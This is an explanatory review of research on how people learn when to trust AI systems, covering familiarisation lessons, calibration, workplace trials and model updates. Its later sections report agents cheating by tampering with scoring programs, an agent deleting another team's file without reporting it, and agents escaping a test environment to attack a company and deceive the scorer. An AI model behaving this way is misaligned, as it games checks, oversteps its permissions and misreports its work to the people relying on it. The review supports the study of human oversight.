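Even in the successful traffic-light task, people with lessons beat the AI alone by only 3.6 points. If people and the AI made independent errors, always choosing whichever of them was right would have given about 95% accuracy, so the lessons achieved roughly a fifth of the available improvement. The rules were part of the problem. In a simulation with people who were right 80% of the time, following ten such rules perfectly gave only 82.2% accuracy. The errors probably overlapped as well, since blurring makes a small traffic light hard to see for both people and machines. The AI was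 right on 90% of photographs with more than five traffic lights, but on only 62% of those with one to four.

It is also unclear what the participants learned, because the descriptions of the ten regions were vague and hard to tell apart. One was of city streets and highways "with typical traffic conditions", and another was of the same kinds of road with varying weather and traffic. A person could hardly use these descriptions to decide whether to trust the AI on a new photograph.

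Practice and feedback may explain much of the gain. Another group scored 80.4% after judging example photographs and getting feedback, without seeing any descriptions or advice. Their examples also came from regions that a different program had found. The two trained groups differed by only 2.2 points, little more than one standard error, so the experiment doesn't show that the full lessons were better than practice with feedback. Mozannar and colleagues nevertheless take the second group's result as evidence that familiarity with the task doesn't explain the benefit, because that group didn't do significantly better than people with no lessons.

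Another possibility, suggested by participants' comments afterwards, is that the lessons mainly taught people when their own eyes would fail them. According to a GPT-4 summary of those comments, people who had taken the lessons tended to use the AI when visibility was poor or objects were far away. They also pressed the button to use the AI's answer more often (25.5% of the time, compared with 16.5% without lessons), but so did the group that got only examples and feedback (24.4%).

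### Why the lessons did not help with exam questions

The rules for the multiple-choice questions were much clearer than those for the photographs. They covered recognisable categories, such as psychology and neuroscience, US politics, or questions that require calculation. So the lessons can't have failed because the rules were vague.

Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. GPT-3.5 was much more accurate than the participants. Each of its answers also came with a one-sentence explanation, which sometimes indicated that the question lacked the necessary information, so people may not have needed a lesson to distrust those answers.

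Despite the difference in accuracy, there was still room for improvement. If people's errors and GPT-3.5's were independent, picking the right answer whenever either had it would have given about 87%, 12 points more than people scored. But the difference means that unnecessary overrides reduce joint accuracy more. In the formula above, joint accuracy becomes 72.9% plus 14.3 points times *f*, minus 34.4 points times *a*. To match the AI, a person must recognise its failures at more than 2.4 times the rate at which they mistrust its correct answers.

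If someone recognised half of an AI's failures and mistook 30% of its correct answers for failures, their class-balanced accuracy would be 60%. If they overrode the AI whenever they predicted a failure, they would gain 3.3 points in a task where they and the AI were each right 79% of the time, but lose 3.2 points with the accuracies from the multiple-choice task. The same mental model would therefore help in one task and do harm in the other, which supports the first explanation. Real people can limit the harm by overriding the AI only when they feel sure of their own answer. The participants evidently did something like this, since they scored slightly higher than GPT-3.5 even without lessons.

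The second explanation remains untested because everyone who worked with GPT-3.5 saw its explanations. A group that saw only its answers would show whether lessons help without these hints. A third possible explanation is the information card, which all groups that worked with the AI got, including those without lessons. If the card for this task gave the AI's accuracy by subject, as the traffic-light card did by type of scene, it may already have contained most of what the lessons taught.

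The researchers didn't test whether the lessons improved anyone's predictions of either AI. We therefore can't conclude from the traffic-light result that a better mental model caused the better decisions, or from the multiple-choice result that people failed to form one.

### Knowing one's own ability

In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person in each was over 21. Some participants saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The researchers made sure that these estimates were calibrated, so when the AI's estimate was 80%, the person was over 21 about 80% of the time. They also told participants that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best. Participants therefore hardly needed a mental model of the AI, but they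 did need to know how accurate they were themselves.

The photographs without AI estimates showed how accurate each person was and how well they knew it. If *R* is 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for a wrong one, and *K* is the person's confidence in it, the measure of calibration was:

*C* = −|average of *R* − average of *K*|

A perfectly calibrated person scores 0. Someone who is right 70% of the time but 90% confident on average scores −0.2.

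AI help improved accuracy on average, and it helped less accurate people more. Among people of equal ability, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 20% more from the AI. If the AI typically added 5 points, for example, they would gain 6. The people who gained the most had low ability and knew it. Less able people tended to judge their own ability less accurately, which kept many of them from benefiting fully. Caplin and colleagues estimate that if everyone were perfectly calibrated, the AI would reduce differences in performance almost twice as much as it did.

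People were randomly assigned to see the AI's estimates or not, so there is solid evidence that seeing them helped on average. But the researchers measured people's calibration without changing it. Well-calibrated people may also pay more attention or be more comfortable with probabilities, and either could help them use the AI. The measure is also rough because it uses averages. A person who is 70% confident about every face and right about 70% of them gets a perfect score of 0, even though they can't tell which of their answers are wrong. The researchers report similar results with more detailed measures.

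This suggests that familiarisation sessions could show people how often they themselves are right on each kind of case, next to the AI's results. Most of the earlier studies left this out. The traffic-light lessons gave both accuracies for each region, but the study had no group that learned only about the AI, so it is unknown how much showing people their own accuracy helps.

People with good information about themselves and the AI may still not work well with it. Caplin and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists read chest X-rays with AI help. The AI was more accurate than about three quarters of the radiologists, yet it didn't improve their performance. They took its estimates into account but combined them incorrectly with their own.

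### Warnings and training at work

Professionals can also rely on an AI for a task they would do well without it. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, an experiment that Harvard's D3 Institute revisited in *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). Some had no AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 after a brief overview of how to write prompts.

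One assignment was to develop and market a new product. GPT-4 did this well, and consultants who used it worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. The other was a brand strategy case with a correct answer. The spreadsheet figures suggested one conclusion, but the interview notes contained clues to a different one, which GPT-4 missed.

| | Correct answers on the strategy case |
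|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 after the overview | 60% |

Most consultants could solve the case on their own, but according to Harvard's D3 Institute, they tended to trust GPT-4's analysis, which led them to the wrong conclusion.

The overview didn't prevent this. BCG says it also covered GPT-4's limitations, yet the consultants who received it did about 11 points worse than those who used GPT-4 without it. That difference is less certain than the harm from using GPT-4 at all. If each group had about 125 consultants, for example, the difference would be just under two standard errors. But the result gives no reason to think that a general warning reduces over-reliance.

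A general warning doesn't help much here because the two assignments called for opposite behaviour. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023) reports that when GPT-4 suited the task, people's attempts to improve its output could make the result worse. On the strategy case, people needed to challenge its output. A consultant who knows only that GPT-4 sometimes makes mistakes can't tell which situation they are in. They needed to know something more specific, such as that it may follow the numbers and overlook contradictory remarks in an interview. The overview told people about GPT-4 but, as far as these accounts describe it, didn't have them predict its answers and see where it failed, so the experiment is weak evidence against a familiarisation phase that does.

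In a March 2026 experiment, Farach and colleagues tried to change how workers think about an AI in general. The researchers work at Microsoft, and the 388 participants were employees of the clothing retailer Gap who used Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. Half got standard training in its features. The others learned to treat it as a "thought partner" instead of a search engine, and practised refining its output over several prompts. Everyone then wrote a response to concerns about AI at the company, and another AI graded the responses out of 20.

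The partnership training didn't significantly improve the average grade, which was 18.1 compared with 17.3 for standard training (*p* = 0.22). The grading left little room for improvement, since 68% of all documents got full marks. After seeing this, the researchers compared the share of documents with full marks, which was 77.0% with partnership training and 61.8% with standard training (*p* = 0.022).

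That comparison counts only people who submitted a document, and 55% of the partnership group didn't, compared with 37% of the standard group. The result reverses when everyone assigned to each kind of training is counted, with 67 of 194 people (35%) producing a perfect document after partnership training and 76 of 194 (39%) after standard training. The training may not have caused the missing documents. The partnership group had its session in the afternoon and the standard group in the morning. The partnership group had also just finished a frustrating exercise in which pairs had to hold a video meeting and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. Many pairs couldn't connect, and 27% produced no document, compared with 4% of pairs who worked however they liked.

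Surveys before and after the training showed that the partnership group became more positive about experimenting with AI. But the first survey came after the frustrating exercise, and Farach and colleagues think people were probably returning to their earlier views. The researchers didn't ask anyone to predict what Copilot would get right or wrong, so even a lasting change in attitude wouldn't show that participants had a more accurate mental model of it.

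## How far does a mental model learned in a short session carry?

Most of the studies above tested people within minutes of training, on the same system and on similar cases. Someone who uses an AI system at work for a year will see failures that no short session covered, and the developer may replace the model several times during that year.

### Failures too rare to see

If a system fails on a share *r* of cases, and a familiarisation phase shows *n* cases picked independently at random, the chance that a person sees no failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

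If a failure occurs in 1% of cases, about six in ten people who see 50 examples would not see it (0.99⁵⁰ = 60.5%). Only about 9% would see it twice or more, and people usually need to see several failures to work out what they have in common. A person would need 299 examples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

If a session shows 50 random cases and no failures, the system's failure rate could still be nearly 6% by the usual 95% standard, because a system that fails 5.8% of the time will have no failures in 5% of such sessions. People who see no failures may conclude, without enough evidence, that the system hardly ever fails.

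The same arithmetic applies to agents that sometimes cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, averaged over 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives a rate of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

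| | Cheating rate | Chance of seeing none in 50 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 67% | 373 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 12% | 72 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 1.5% | 36 |

So 50 runs would show no cheating about two times in three for GPT-6.2 Astra, and about one time in eight for the two Claude models. The cheating rates behind these figures are uncertain. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so the chance of seeing no cheating in 50 of its runs could be anywhere from 2% to 55%.

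The calculation treats every run as an independent draw, but an agent may cheat often in one situation and never in others. An average of 0.8% could mean that it cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 scenarios. If each user's work resembled just one scenario, 24 users out of 25 would never see the agent cheat, however long they watched.

It also assumes that people recognise cheating when they see it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to check an agent's full sequence of reasoning and actions for cheating, but treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some instances. If a person noticed only half of the cheating by an agent that cheats in 4.1% of runs, the chance of noticing none in 50 runs would rise from 12% to about 35%.

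Finally, the user's tasks may give the agent more or fewer opportunities to cheat than the tracker's scenarios. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes another test, CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Opus 5.5 had a cheating probability of 11% on it, well over twice its rate on Gray Swan's scenarios.

A session can easily miss behaviour that a regular user will soon see. On the same assumptions, someone who starts 20 runs a day with an agent that is dishonest in 4.1% of runs would get at least one dishonest run on 57% of days. If the rate were 0.8%, they would have a 55% chance of getting one within five days. TechRadar quotes a similar warning from Gray Swan, which wants rates very close to zero because agents have many chances to cheat in a normal day's work.

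### Training with deliberate failures

Industrial automation researchers were deliberately showing people failures during training long before today's AI systems. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people supervise a simulated life support system while doing several other tasks. An automated aid raised an alarm when it detected a fault and suggested a cause. During training, some participants experienced faults that triggered no alarm. The others only learned that the aid might fail.

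People using such an aid can make omission errors, where they overlook a problem because the aid didn't report it, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong recommendation. The blind user with the medicine bottle could miss a warning that the application left out, or take the wrong dose because the application misread it.

Experiencing missed alarms reduced omission errors and complacency about the alarms, but had no effect on commission errors or complacency about the aid's diagnoses. Participants apparently learned about the particular failure they had seen without becoming more suspicious of the aid in general. Similarly, Mozannar and colleagues' workers did worse at deferring on topics their lessons hadn't covered.

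The comparison with people who only received a warning suggests that people learn something from seeing a failure that they don't learn from hearing about it. However, with 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on commission errors. It also can't show whether wrong diagnoses during training would have made people check later diagnoses more carefully.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, is more pessimistic. It concludes that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, the tendency to make omission and commission errors with an imperfect aid. Experts are affected as well as novices. The reduction in omission errors suggests that the second conclusion is a little too strong, although reducing these errors is not the same as preventing them. Complacency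 arises mainly when several tasks compete for people's attention, so someone who spots every failure in a quiet familiarisation session may still miss one when busy.

Deliberately including failures among the teaching examples can also give people a false idea of how often a system fails. If 5 of 50 examples show a failure that really occurs 1% of the time, the session makes it look ten times as common as it is. A designer can correct this by telling people the true rate, if someone has measured it.

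### When the developer updates the system

An update can make an accurate mental model wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may make worse decisions about them even though the new version is more accurate overall.

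Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to people's expectations. An update is compatible with one user's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the user trusted the old one and it was right. Since developers can rarely track each user's mental model, the researchers also define a score that doesn't depend on the user. If *A*₁(*x*) is 1 when the old version gets case *x* right and 0 otherwise, and *A*₂(*x*) is the same for the new version, then:

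*C* = Σ *A*₁(*x*)*A*₂(*x*) / Σ *A*₁(*x*)

*C* is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 85. If the new version also gets all 80 right, *C* is 1. If all 15 of its errors fall on cases that the old version got right, *C* is 65/80, or about 0.81.

That difference can matter far more than the five extra correct answers. In the assembly-line game described earlier, workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation from the AI, Marvin, and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. A worker who knew exactly when Marvin failed would earn $3.20 per 100 objects with the old version. With the compatible update, they would still earn $3.20 without learning anything new, and $3.40 once they noticed the improvement. With the incompatible update, they would keep accepting the same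 80 recommendations, but 15 would now be wrong, so they would earn 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents.

In a test of updates, workers played 150 rounds of this game, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% at round 75. For one group, Marvin's errors followed the same pattern as before. For another, they followed a narrower pattern, such as small blue squares instead of all blue squares, so there were no new errors. For a third, the new pattern included objects that Marvin had previously got right.

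Compatible updates to Marvin, the AI system, improved the workers' results. The incompatible update made Marvin more accurate but lowered results so much that workers who received it did worse than workers whose Marvin had never changed, because they had to learn the new pattern at their own expense.

The loss may be temporary, since people relearn and then benefit from the higher accuracy, but recovering it can take a long time. Suppose a worker with the worst-case update above needs 30 objects to learn the new pattern. While learning, they earn 3 cents less per object than with the old version, a total loss of 90 cents. Afterwards they earn only 0.2 cents more per object, so they need another 450 objects to break even. If the next incompatible update arrives before then, they would have been better off with neither update.

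### How compatible real updates are

Bansal and colleagues tested whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates by training classifiers on 200 examples and then new ones on 5,000. The classifiers predicted whether convicts would reoffend, whether borrowers would fail to repay and whether patients would die in hospital. The new classifiers performed better in all six comparisons, but their compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst case, the new classifier for hospital deaths was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one had predicted correctly.

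These figures may exaggerate the problem for mature products. A classifier trained on 200 examples is crude, so its replacement is likely to differ from it a lot. The researchers also measured improvement by how well the classifiers ranked cases by risk, not by how often they were right. With a score of 0.40, the new classifier could have been right more often than the old one only if the old one was right in at most 62.5% of cases.

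Developers can make updates more compatible by changing what the new version learns from. Training normally minimises a loss *L*, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors:

*L꜀* = *L* + *λ* · 1[the old version was right] · *L*

With *λ* = 1, for example, an error on a case that the old version got right counts twice. The researchers found that developers could usually gain some compatibility with little loss of performance, but that high compatibility made the classifiers noticeably worse. They also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities, but the new version then learns the old one's mistakes too.

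*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users, using groups of people in a data set as stand-ins. The benefit varied widely between groups. One version of the penalty improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 72% for a group labelled "wife", but for a group labelled "own child", no version improved it by more than 4% and three made it over 20% worse.

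The compatibility score reflects only changes that affect failure prediction. If the visual question answering model's usual wrong answer to counting questions changed from "2" to "3", its score would stay the same, but people who had learned to predict its exact answers would do much worse.

### Moving to another model

Chandrasekaran and colleagues asked in 2017 whether a person's mental model becomes outdated as AI improves. They say that in informal studies, people's skill at predicting one visual question answering model carried over to another, but give no figures. This is plausible for models trained on the same data, because they would probably share habits such as answering "white" to questions about colour. The remark is weaker evidence about models from different developers or generations.

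An agent's behaviour can change a lot between versions. Faisal reports a cheating rate of 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, and the Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%. A person who had learned to expect cheating from Gemini 3.8 Flash would be far too suspicious of the Gemini 4 models, while someone who switched from Gemini 4 to 3.8 Flash, perhaps to save money, would trust it far too much.

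These averages don't show whether the newer models cheat in the same situations as the older ones. If they do, part of a person's mental model would still be useful, because the person would know in which situations to expect cheating. To test this directly, researchers could train people on one version, have them predict the next, and compare them with people trained on the new version and people with no training.

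Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest a new familiarisation phase with every major update. This could require many sessions, but each could be short if it focused on cases where the old and new versions differ. Developers can find such cases automatically by running both versions on the same inputs. Bansal and colleagues point out that a more compatible update leaves people with less to relearn.

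### New settings and longer tasks

Even if the model stays the same, people may use it in ways that the session didn't cover. For example, the people who watched HERB's arm didn't improve on positions at the edge of the table. An agent's instructions can also change its behaviour, as can the system prompts discussed earlier. According to IT Brew, a researcher behind CheatBench said that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control.

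Agents that work on long tasks are also harder to sample. In failure prediction, workers went through 50 photographs in about 10 minutes, but 50 runs of an agent could take days. Someone who watches five runs of an agent that cheats in 4.1% of runs has an 81% chance of seeing no cheating. Predicting every step of a long task is even harder. If errors are independent, someone who predicts each action correctly 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of predicting 20 in a row correctly.

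The final result may not show what went wrong along the way. Faisal describes an example from Gray Swan's tests in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A user who checked only the free space would have counted the run as a success.

Some behaviour may appear only when many agents run together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which had no permission to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's scoring program. A person who had practised with one agent at a time would have had no chance to see this kind of behaviour.

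### Training alongside the system

Familiarisation with high-stakes systems could take much longer and begin before the system is finished. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that people who work with autonomous systems in fields such as war and medicine act as "handlers", like soldiers who work with combat dogs.

Wood argues that an AI system that adapts to its surroundings will always be partly unpredictable. A dog is too, but its handler learns to sense when it is likely to misbehave by training with it, without knowing how its brain works. Someone who buys a fully trained dog doesn't have this sense. Wood concludes that familiarity matters more than transparency and that handlers should take part in an AI system's training. They would see the data it learns from, the mistakes it makes and how engineers correct them. They would also try to trick or break it. After each deployment,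 they would help find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining.

Handlers would see far more cases than anyone could in a short session, including failures they had provoked themselves. They would also know about each update, because they would have taken part in it. But Wood doesn't test this argument with an experiment, and long experience may not be enough. The review of automation research found complacency among experts too. Wood also acknowledges that familiarity doesn't translate directly into better predictions. Pet owners can often tell that something is wrong with their animal, but they don't always predict its behaviour well, so Wood thinks handlers would also need some technical knowledge.

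The comparison with dogs has other weaknesses, several of which Wood discusses. An error in a networked AI system may spread to many machines, whereas a dog's mistake affects only that dog. Handlers can learn to recognise the fear or excitement that leads a dog to make mistakes, but an AI system may fail because of bad training data or an enemy's electronic interference. Handlers may also become too attached to a robot. Wood cites a news report about a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a disabled one.

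The proposal is also expensive, and Wood intends it for systems whose mistakes can kill people. Wood thinks simple guidelines are usually enough for low-stakes tools. Most people who use a commercial model couldn't take part in its training.

### Short repeated sessions

The 2017 experiment doesn't show how much its workers would have remembered a week later. Psychologists have found that people tend to remember material better when they spread practice over several days than when they do it all at once. Repeated short sessions with an AI system may therefore help people remember how it behaves, though a mental model of a system is not quite like a list of facts. People could also write down the rules they learn and keep them in view, as Mozannar and colleagues' workers did, so that they have less to remember.

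Repeated sessions also make people more likely to see rare failures. If a failure occurs in 1% of cases, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 40% in one session of 50 random examples and about 95% over six sessions with new examples each time. At the pace of the 2017 experiment, six sessions of failure prediction would take about an hour. But if the developer updated the model after the third session, the first 150 examples might no longer be a reliable guide to any behaviour the update changed.
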